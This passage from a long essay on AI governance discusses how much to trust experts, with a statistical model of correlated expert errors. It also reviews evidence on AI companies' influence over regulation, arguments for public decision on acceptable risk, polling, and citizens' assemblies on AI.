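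To his credit, Yudkowsky mentions some of his mistakes in his chapter. He had backed a mistaken theory of obesity, and he lost a bet with a friend because AI improved faster than he expected on certain measures. Outsiders need a track record as much as insiders do, but theirs is often harder to find because nobody has recorded how their predictions turned out.

Outsiders also copy each other's views. In *The problem of graceful deference*, an AI safety researcher remembers giving people a technical argument in 2016 for working on decision theory. The researcher now thinks a better answer would have been that Yudkowsky was working on it. When many people defer like this, the opinion of a few starts to look like a consensus, and if those few are wrong, so is everyone who relied on them.

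### Why more experts may add little

Goldman shows with probability theory why copied opinions count for nothing. Suppose an expert accepts a claim 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false. Learning that the expert accepts it multiplies the odds in its favour by 4, so a novice who started at 50 per cent should move to 80 per cent. If a second expert of equal skill reaches the same view independently, the odds rise by another factor of 4, and the novice should move to about 94 per cent. In general, the second expert multiplies the odds by

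P(second accepts it, given that the first does and it is true) / P(second accepts it, given that the first does and it is false).

If the second expert always copies the first, both probabilities are 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the novice should stay at 80 per cent. A hundred more copyists would make no difference. The same is true of a follower who agrees with the first expert only half the time, if that agreement does not depend on whether the claim is true.

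Most experts fall somewhere between copying and complete independence. Suppose *n* experts each estimate a number, such as the percentage of companies that will suffer a serious AI-enabled attack next year. Each estimate equals the truth plus an error. The errors all have the same variance, *σ*², and any two have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of the estimates then has an error variance of

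*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

With independent experts this would be *σ*²/*n*. The correlated group is therefore as good as a smaller group of independent experts, whose number is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If the correlation between experts' errors, *r*, is 0.5, then 13 experts count as 13/7, or about 1.9, independent opinions, and 100 experts count as 100/50.5, or about 2.0. Averaging cancels only the errors that experts do not share, so the effective number of opinions cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

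Experts may also lean the same way on question after question, for instance by always expecting too many attacks. If this shared bias is *b*, the average squared error becomes

*b*² + *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

Since *b*² does not depend on *n*, adding experts never reduces it, even if their other errors are independent. The table assumes that individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

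| Experts | Effective number, *r* = 0.1 | Effective number, *r* = 0.5 | Typical error, *r* = 0.5, no bias | Typical error, *r* = 0.5, bias of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 22.4 |
| 13 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 14.7 | 17.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 14.2 | 17.4 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 2.0 | 14.1 | 17.3 |

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. The true figure for AI experts could be higher or lower, and it probably varies by question. At that correlation, the 96 experts behind the international AI safety report would count as about two people, but they came from many countries and disciplines, so their errors may be less closely related. Ordinary citizens also share errors, for example from reading the same news, so the formula does not justify replacing experts with a crowd.

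Correlated errors are a reason to choose experts who are likely to make different mistakes. If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5 within each field and zero between fields, 50 machine learning researchers and 50 economists count as about 3.9 independent opinions, nearly twice as many as 100 machine learning researchers. A bias that both fields share would remain, and because the experts would agree with one another, the only sure way to find it is to compare their past forecasts with what happened.

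## The case that industry interests shape expert advice

Experts who trained together may share a bias, and so may experts who depend on the same few companies for jobs, data and information. Critics of industry influence worry about this dependence, and most explain its effects with a theory of regulatory capture. These theories differ on how capture happens and whether anyone has to intend it.

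### How capture works

In 1971 the economist George Stigler challenged the idea that governments regulate mainly to correct market failures. He argued that an industry usually acquires the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", but it has become the best-known statement of the idea.

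Stigler's argument depends on how a rule's gains and costs are distributed. Suppose a rule earns ten companies $10 million each and costs 100 million customers $1 each. The totals are equal, but each company has good reason to spend a few million dollars defending the rule, while a customer who took an afternoon to read it would lose more than a dollar's worth of time. Ten companies can also agree fairly easily on who will pay the lobbyists, whereas each customer can hope somebody else will do the work. Stigler took this point about small groups from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), an economics publication. The companies can then reward helpful politicians with campaign money, or with jobs after they leave office.

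Officials with nothing to gain may also favour an industry. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, offers one explanation, based largely on pollution rules. US law requires an agency to consider everything that people submit about a proposed rule, and sets no limit on how much they may send. Companies can afford to send a great deal, including technical comments, follow-up memos and petitions to reconsider. Groups with less money cannot keep up and drop out, so the agency loses the critics who might have told it which submissions to ignore. A company can win this way without persuading anyone. Wagner calls this information capture, and thinks it can happen even when officials are determined to resist and no company is trying to manipulate them.

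Writers on AI often use the term more broadly, to include cases where companies gain influence by withholding information. The danger is similar in both cases because, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out, the companies that officials turn to for expertise have a stake in the policies.

Officials can also come to see the world as the industry does. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor Kwak (2014) asks why American bank regulators gave banks much of what they wanted for most of two decades, including looser limits on risk. He doubts that money and career hopes fully explain this. He suggests that officials are more easily persuaded by people who seem to belong to their own group, who have higher status, or who move in the same social circles. In one experiment he cites, researchers called some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the choice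 was effectively random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by people setting up a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's regulator.

Kwak admits that usually nobody can prove that cultural capture decided a policy, because officials always have other reasons for what they believe. Many economists, for example, sincerely thought that less regulated banks would make credit cheaper. His theory and Wagner's also don't fully fit the definition of capture that Carpenter and Moss use, which requires the industry to push policy away from the public interest on purpose. An agency could be overwhelmed by paperwork, or admire the people it regulates, without any company intending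 it. Rules against conflicts of interest would do little about either problem, since the officials may own no shares and want no job in the industry.

### What AI policy experts fear

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues carried out 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about industry influence on US policy for general-purpose AI. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, think tank staff and grantmakers. Four of the interviews were with people from European or British organisations. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Some also feared rules that favoured some goals, such as innovation, over others.

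Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which is what most people in AI policy mean by capture. One of the three thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Another said AI companies were not trying to protect a market because they had not yet found a way to make money from their products, which may have been truer in early 2024 than it is now.

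The researchers also asked how companies exert influence. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts considered a channel important.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would make the US lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels with officials |
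| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university laboratories and research centres |
| Information management | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to a "cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing officials through the press |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Promising to fund candidates who oppose regulation |
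| Information overload | 1 | Sending many comments on a government risk framework |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing the work of bodies that write technical standards |

Information overload, the problem Wagner described, came up in only one interview. The experts worried much more about companies deciding which questions officials ask. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know the details best, and compared it to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

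These counts measure what interviewees believed, which is weak evidence of how much influence a channel has. The researchers showed interviewees a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, so the answers may partly reflect the list. They found interviewees through searches, lists of experts and personal referrals, and approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Company staff might have described the same meetings as useful technical advice. But this kind of influence mostly happens in private, and people who have worked in Congress are better placed than most to notice it.

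Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They also proposed 14 goals for regulation, from preventing harm to legal certainty. People who want different things from a policy will disagree about whether an industry has corrupted it. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* describes a common form of this disagreement, in which the left sees capture in weak laws and the right sees it in strict laws that burden small companies. A single company could seek both kinds of law, first fighting a rule for as long as it can and then asking for a version that matches its existing practices, so that only its competitors have to spend money to comply.

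### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for industry influence in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms of influence, including lobbying, private meetings, bribery, retaliation against whistleblowers, exaggerating what AI can do, and "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of ethics while doing little to protect it. Two researchers read each article and marked any mechanisms they found. They counted 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles. The most common kinds involved shaping public debate, or breaking and stretching laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. In 49 articles they also found arguments that served to justify the influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

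The choice of articles strongly affected these results. Twenty-five came from a collection the researchers had built while discussing regulatory capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own articles but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. That gap reflects how people choose and write news stories more than how often companies lobby. The researchers had also kept only Reuters articles whose headlines contained words such as "OpenAI", "Google", "antitrust" or "regulation", which made the articles more likely to describe companies in dispute with governments.

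The two readers often disagreed at first. Before discussing their answers, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35. They then talked through their disagreements and dropped any claims they couldn't agree on. This probably removed some mistakes, but another pair of readers might have reached a different total.

Even a perfect count would not measure capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. When a company breaks a privacy law, the regulator may be doing its best to punish it. Lobbying may fail to change a policy, or may even improve it. Birhane and colleagues accept that their results do not measure how much capture occurs or what it causes, although they also urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their list is more useful as a guide for investigators than as an estimate of how common capture is.

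### Why agreement does not prove capture

Much of the research on capture treats rules that suit an industry as evidence of it. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) object that generations of researchers found a correlation between an industry's wishes and an agency's decisions but seldom ruled out innocent explanations. Voters may have wanted the same decisions, or officials may have had sensible reasons to give some companies' circumstances extra weight.

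Stigler advised scholars to infer a law's purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll warned that almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss give the example of US limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large mills had paid to meet the limits, they stopped asking the government to change them. The economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they now valued the limits as a barrier to new competitors. But American rules are hard to change for many other reasons, and the public may have liked these limits.

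When an AI company already tests its models for dangerous capabilities and supports a law requiring such tests, it is in much the same position as the textile mills. It may support the law because it wants to burden smaller rivals or because it thinks the tests are a good idea, and its support alone doesn't show which.

Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a co-founder of the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed raised this case independently. It shows that Mistral wanted the exemption and had a well-connected person asking for it. But to call the result capture, a critic would also have to show that the exemption harmed the public and that France's government would not have supported its national AI company anyway.

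### What companies tell regulators in writing

Public comments allow a more direct test of part of the theory. When a US agency plans a rule or wants information, it usually invites anyone to comment and publishes the responses. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected the comments on 40 AI-related requests from ten federal agencies. They began with 13,698 comments and removed those shorter than two pages, near-identical letters from mass campaigns and files they could not read. That left 2,664 comments, of which businesses wrote 709, more than any other group.

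The researchers used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify every source cited in each comment. In a test on hand-marked documents, it found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations, depending on their type, but roughly a fifth of what it picked out was wrong. The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared groups of commenters, controlling for comment length.

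Business comments contained less evidence than those of every other group except individuals, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming regulators with evidence. According to the researchers' statistical model, in a comment of typical length, individuals cite between 2 and 3 sources, businesses about 4, trade associations about 7, government bodies and civil society groups about 9 each, and universities nearly 10. Businesses relied heavily on websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate.

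Just over half of all commenters cited their own work at least once, so companies were not unusual in this either. Only 38 commenters, or 5 per cent, produced 55 per cent of these citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, made up 64 per cent of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. That comparison rests on only 117 business citations, and the researchers present it as a lead for later work.

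Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This seems right for citations, but the study does not rule out several ways the theory could still be true.

The comparison holds length constant, but Wagner's concern is partly about length. An agency has more work to do reading a 60-page comment than a 6-page one, however many sources each page contains. The researchers also excluded attachments, such as appended reports, because they wanted to study what commenters cited themselves. A company that has the only data on its own model has nothing to cite. It can describe its tests and ask the agency to take its word, but its comment would appear in this study as one with little evidence. The nine interviews that raised information management concerned this kind of withholding.

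Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at about three times the rate that businesses did and cited government documents at more than twice the rate that businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may leave formal legal arguments to their associations. If so, companies' own comments understate how much evidence the industry supplies, though the associations still cited no more than universities and civil society groups did.

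The study also could not test whether the comments worked, since many of the government requests have not led to any regulation. The earlier research that Tran and colleagues review is mixed. Some of it found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love, who studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies may discuss a company's comment at length mainly to protect themselves in court.

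The researchers' data do not support their description of civil society groups as "honest brokers" who widen the range of choices before an agency. They counted the sources that commenters cited but did not record what the commenters used them to argue, and a campaign group could cite fifty papers that all support the same policy.

### Lobbying and election money

Companies have other ways to reach officials, some of which leave a public record. In the United States, the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite from the campaign group Public Citizen. That same year, 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. These records show who got access, but not what anyone said or whether an official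 changed course afterwards.

Election spending has grown too. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Musk also had interests in cars, rockets and social media, so counting all of this as spending on AI policy would be misleading. A clearer example is a political fund launched in 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its backers pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the AI industry.

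A promise of money may influence politicians before anyone spends it. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who wanted to hold back American technology. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials read this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If a politician dropped a bill because of the announcement, spending records would not show it.

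Well-funded industries sometimes lose policy fights. During the COVID-19 pandemic, campaigners wanted a temporary waiver of world trade rules on intellectual property so that more countries could produce vaccines and treatments. Drug companies resisted, but public organising in 2021 helped push the US government to change its position. Stigler's argument depends on most people ignoring a rule because it costs each of them so little, and the pandemic gave millions of people a reason to care about these rules. Most decisions about AI, such as the wording of a testing standard, are unlikely to attract that much public attention.

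### Evidence that would show capture

To tell capture from mere agreement, an investigator would first need a standard for the public interest that does not depend on the investigator's own politics. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that legislation could often serve as one. If an agency keeps departing from a law's purpose in the direction the industry wants, that is at least a reason to look more closely. But companies may have influenced the law itself, in which case an agency could follow it faithfully and still serve the industry.

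The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would be a good place to test for industry influence. The AI Act promises a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and the code is supposed to help put the Act into effect. Industry took part in the drafting, and Birhane and colleagues describe successive drafts growing weaker until protections for human rights became optional. By their account, the code moved away from the Act's standard, but evidence of who caused the change is missing.

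Dated drafts, meeting records and companies' requested changes could help fill the gap. The case for capture would be much stronger if the drafters had rejected a change, met a company that wanted it, and then adopted it in the company's own words without giving a new reason. It would be weaker if consumer groups or independent engineers had asked for the same change. Investigators would also need to count the requests that drafters refused, because counting only the successful ones would overstate a company's influence. Private documents are important for establishing intent because, as Wei and colleagues note, many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

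Few cases have met this high standard. Carpenter and Moss think the closest American example may be the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled which airlines could enter the market. Witnesses told Congress in 1975 that the board had used its powers to favour the airlines, but even in this case Carpenter and Moss question whether anyone has properly shown that the airlines' own actions caused this.

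It is also unclear who should do the investigating. Carpenter warns that universities increasingly rely on money from companies and governments. US senator Sheldon Whitehouse has proposed giving the job to inspectors general, the officials who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies. Carpenter likes the idea because they have the powers to trace an industry's influence, but worries that they are already too busy.

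## The case that the public should decide how much risk to accept

Advocates of public decision think experts should not settle how much AI risk is acceptable, even if they know the odds perfectly and have nothing to gain. They see the choice much like surgery, where the surgeon decides where to cut but the patient decides whether to have the operation. Suppose the surgeon explains that the operation stops the pain in nine cases out of ten and leaves one patient in 200 unable to walk. Two sensible patients could hear this and choose differently, and the surgeon could not use surgical skill to show that either had chosen wrongly.

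### Knowing better and having authority

An old argument against democracy holds that political questions have right answers, that only a few people know them, and that those few should therefore rule. Some democrats reply that there are no right answers, and others that many people know them. David Estlund finds neither reply conclusive, as the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen explains in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012). Estlund objects instead to the inference that people who know the right answers should therefore rule.

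In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy", and he answers the expert who makes it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but thinks this leaves open who should govern.

An expert needs more than knowledge to justify having authority. Estlund thinks the justification must also rest on a principle that all reasonable people could accept. Even if one religion is true, for example, its followers cannot claim to rule everyone else on that basis, because reasonable people doubt it. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund used the same reasoning against the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought economists understood policy much better than voters did. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or college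 graduates would govern better, and Estlund thinks this is enough to defeat those groups' claim to extra votes, even if the doubt is mistaken.

This standard is demanding, and a critic can question whether democracy meets it, since reasonable people also disagree about majority rule. Estlund answers that democracy does not require anyone to accept that some citizens are better judges than others, and that it still does better than picking policies at random.

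His argument leaves a large role for experts. A legislature can let a drug regulator approve medicines, for example, because the regulator's authority then comes from the legislature. Like Brennan's principle, the argument applies less directly to AI companies, which expose people to risk but do not give them orders. Drivers also expose pedestrians to risk, but they do so under traffic laws that the pedestrians had a vote on.

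### Dewey's reply to Lippmann

The American philosopher John Dewey thought the public also has knowledge that experts lack. His 1926 lectures, published as *The Public and Its Problems*, responded to Lippmann's claim that outsiders cannot direct public affairs. Ralston writes in *Deliberative Democracy as a Matter of Public Spirit* that many intellectuals of the time shared Lippmann's low expectations of popular government. People now call this the Lippmann–Dewey debate, although Lippmann may never have considered it a debate.

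Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's account of how confused the public was. But he wrote that "the man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches", even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. He also thought that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. A nurse who has worked through a cyberattack that shut down computers for a week knows things about its severity that OpenAI's testers do not.

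Dewey's argument relies on people having experienced the harm they are judging. It is strong for harms that people already experience, such as AI-assisted fraud or job loss, but weaker for a catastrophe that has never happened, about which the nurse and the tester are both guessing. Dewey wanted better "methods and conditions of debate, discussion and persuasion" but designed no institution to provide them.

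### How much evidence is enough

Values can also affect what experts report as fact. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much stronger evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers call the danger of acting on a wrong conclusion "inductive risk".

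OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra. Given the same test results, it could have said instead that it had no proof Astra warranted that rating. Its choice of statement put the burden on showing that the model was safe, which makes sense if missing a dangerous model is worse than delaying a harmless one.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all, because they can report a probability and let other people act on it. A doctor about to vaccinate a child and a vet about to vaccinate a monkey may need different degrees of confidence in the same batch of polio vaccine, so no single standard of proof could suit both. Rudner had expected this objection, and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 3 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that 3 per cent is the right figure, which also takes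 evidence. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that values are needed to decide how to act but not to decide what to believe. Henschen argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Rudner's defenders have not refuted either objection.

The public has a role whether Jeffrey or Rudner is right. If Jeffrey is right, experts should supply the probabilities and leave the decision to someone else. If Rudner is right, experts' values have already affected the probabilities, and the public has good reason to ask what those values are.

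Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found that scientists make such choices well before they reach any conclusion. In one of her examples, a study fed rats dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who later examined the same slides of the rats' livers counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who worries most about missing a danger will tend to call a borderline slide malignant, while one who worries about needless regulation will tend to call it benign. AI testers have borderline cases too. If a model completes most of a cyberattack but needs one hint from a human, somebody has to decide whether to count it as a success.

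In later work, Douglas argues that values can help determine how much evidence is enough, but cannot take the place of evidence.

### Agreeing on the odds and disagreeing about the safeguard

Suppose experts overcome all these difficulties and agree on a probability, *p*, that a certain loss will occur. A safeguard costing *C* would prevent the loss, which someone values at *L*. As when a government weighs a restriction against a catastrophe, the safeguard is worth having if the expected loss, *pL*, is greater than *C*, or in other words if

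*p* > *C*/*L*.

Two people agree that *p* is 1 per cent. The first values the loss at 50*C*, so her threshold is 1/50, or 2 per cent, and she would do without the safeguard. The second values it at 200*C*, so his threshold is 0.5 per cent, and he wants the safeguard. If the loss were a month without working computers in a region's hospitals, she might be thinking mainly of the repair bill and he of the patients who would die. They agree about AI, so a better test of the model would not resolve their disagreement unless it changed the 1 per cent.

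A company may have a higher threshold than either person because it pays for the safeguard but bears only part of the loss. The company in the table accepts the second person's valuation but would bear only a tenth of the loss.

| Who decides | Loss to the decider | Threshold if the safeguard always works | Threshold if it prevents half the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 50*C* | 2% | 4% |
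| Second person | 200*C* | 0.5% | 1% |
| Company bearing a tenth of the loss | 20*C* | 5% | 10% |

Experts can still sometimes settle the disagreement between the two people. If new evidence raised the probability to 3 per cent, both would want a safeguard that always works, and if it lowered the probability to 0.3 per cent, neither would. Their values lead them to different choices only when the probability is between 0.5 and 2 per cent. The formula also assumes that a 1 per cent chance of losing 200*C* is as bad as a certain loss of 2*C*. Someone who especially dreads catastrophes might accept a certain loss of more than 2*C* to avoid that risk, and experts cannot correct that preference either.

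### Whether mixed groups reason better

Some people who want the public to decide also claim that a varied group of ordinary people will reason better than a group of experts. They often rely on a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In one of its computer simulations, each of 2,000 points on a circle has a random value, and problem solvers search for the highest. A solver might check the points 3, 7 and 12 places ahead and move whenever it finds a higher value. When one member of a team gets stuck, another continues from the same point. Teams of randomly picked solvers did slightly better than teams of the best individual solvers, because the best ones used similar rules and got stuck in the same places.

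Hong and Page also proved a theorem that supports the same conclusion, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore made it central to her case for "open democracy", which gives randomly selected citizens a large role in making laws. Abigail Thompson, a mathematician, objected that the theorem is nearly trivial. It assumes that whenever the group has a wrong answer, some solver in the pool can improve on it. A large enough random team will include all those solvers, so it always finds the best answer. The team of top performers consists of copies of a single solver who sometimes fails. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends the criticism to Landemore's argument.

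*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, which defends Hong and Page, calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms of their theorem wrong, misleading or irrelevant, but finds value in her point that the result depends on randomness. In *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, Barrett (2025) also thinks critics have been too quick to dismiss the theorem's relevance to real democracies.

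People have applied the result widely. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise* reports that the work behind it has reached NASA and featured in a brief to the US Supreme Court. But real expertise depends on skill at one problem carrying over to similar ones. When researchers made the simulated problems less random, so that skill did carry over, randomly chosen teams could lose their advantage.

A more basic limitation for decisions about acceptable risk is that the model's solvers all agree on which of two options is better, while the two people with the safeguard disagree about that. Estlund's argument does not depend on the theorem, which could at most support including more kinds of people in the search for good policies. A varied group of experts might search just as well.

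### What the polls record

In September 2026, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 per cent thought too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The survey of 2,140 people had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought the pace was too fast.

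In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Fifty-two per cent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Only 24 per cent had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies.

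The general unease looks real, even though people may answer such questions without having thought about them before. If they were doing so, one sign would be a sharp drop in firm opinions when a survey makes it easy to avoid giving one. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16 per cent said they were not sure, but 63 per cent still chose "too quickly", almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll seven months later.

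It is less clear how much people would give up because of this concern. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 per cent of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. Some may have thought that politicians could do nothing about the risk. Others may have agreed with an alarming statement but worried more about other things. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The question did not specify how much slower development would be, so the answers cannot show where people would set the threshold for acceptable risk.

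Polls also show no clear public agreement on who should decide. In a Fox News survey, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to AI, but they agreed much less about who should regulate it (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither main party to handle AI well. Americans also do not want public values to displace science. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked how to divide the focus of policy debates, people on average gave 57 per cent to science and 42 per cent to the public's values.

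### Citizens' panels on AI

A citizens' panel is meant to give ordinary people the time and information that a poll does not. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who completed a questionnaire, 177 offered to take part. The organisers picked the members from these volunteers by a lottery weighted for age, sex, education and political position.

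The volunteers were more educated than the other respondents, and fewer of them were on the right. The lottery corrected the educational imbalance better than the political one. Of the 37 members who gave their political position, only three chose one of the three most right-wing points on an 11-point scale. Only about a tenth of the people invited had replied, so even if the members had matched the respondents perfectly, they might not have matched the population.

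Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center who helped organise the assembly, gave the introductory talk and spoke again the next day. Members also heard from two national politicians and Olga Baranova of CH++, a group that wants more scientific and technical knowledge in Swiss politics. By the end, members on average reported a more favourable view of AI. Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and secure funding for AI research, with EPFL named as one possible recipient.

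Members may have arrived ready to support university research, rather than being persuaded by EPFL to fund EPFL. In a questionnaire completed before any briefing, 57 per cent of respondents had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. This is better evidence that EPFL did not sway members than their rating of its team's neutrality, 9.8 out of 11, because a novice can fail to notice a slanted briefing. But without a similar group that answered the same questions and heard no speakers, nobody can tell how much the briefing contributed.

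The members chose their own topics, and none of their proposals set a limit on how much risk a developer may take. They did call for limits on autonomous decisions by AI systems. The organisers offered the results as a "working basis" for later debate, and no authority had to act on them.

AI companies had a larger role in a forum that Stanford University ran the same month. Its partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* describes how 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. The forum used deliberative polling, in which a representative sample receives balanced information, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and answers a survey.

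Universities and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but during discussion they became open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. These views are useful to a company designing an agent, but according to Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the forum's agenda came from questions the industry was already considering. A briefing can be fair about when an agent should ask permission and still leave out whether companies should release the agent.

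The companies' reactions gave little sign that the forum had changed their plans. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of areas the company was already focusing on. This may mean the public and Cohere agree, but it is not evidence that the forum influenced the company.

In October 2025 Stanford held another deliberative poll, on proposals in a Colorado law about AI systems that make decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier forum for Meta had 1,545 participants and a control group of 1,108. Control groups matter because opinions can change for other reasons while a panel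 is meeting. If support for a rule rose by 15 points among participants and by 8 points among people who only answered the surveys, the deliberation would account for about 7 points.

### Speed and authority

Panels are slow. The Swiss assembly took about three months from its first meeting to its published report, while Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders a lead of only a few weeks. Starting a panel can take even longer. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*). It did so again in June 2026, and its vice chair was still urging the government to set one up (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

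A standing panel would avoid some of this delay. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* proposes a permanent one for Britain. Such a panel could not rule on each new model, but, like a legislature, it could set limits in advance on the probability of a given harm. Believing in public deliberation does not settle which AI questions an assembly should handle, as Xiyue (2026) recognises in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. Risk limits seem better suited to an assembly than questions about how to test a model.

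Estlund's question also applies to the panels themselves. The 40 people in Lausanne were chosen by lottery rather than elected, and a lottery does not make them anyone's boss. The philosopher Cristina Lafont has pointed out that if deliberation changes the members' minds, many people outside may disagree with the panel and feel that it does not represent them. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* replies that a panel represents what the whole public would think under good conditions. This is a good reason for a legislature to listen to a panel, but not for a panel to replace the legislature.

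A national panel also leaves out most of the people a powerful model could harm. An opinion piece in Fortune (2023) proposed a global assembly to agree on basic limits for AI, and local assemblies to write policies for their own countries. Countries could choose whether to adopt the global assembly's limits.

### Evidence that panels improve decisions

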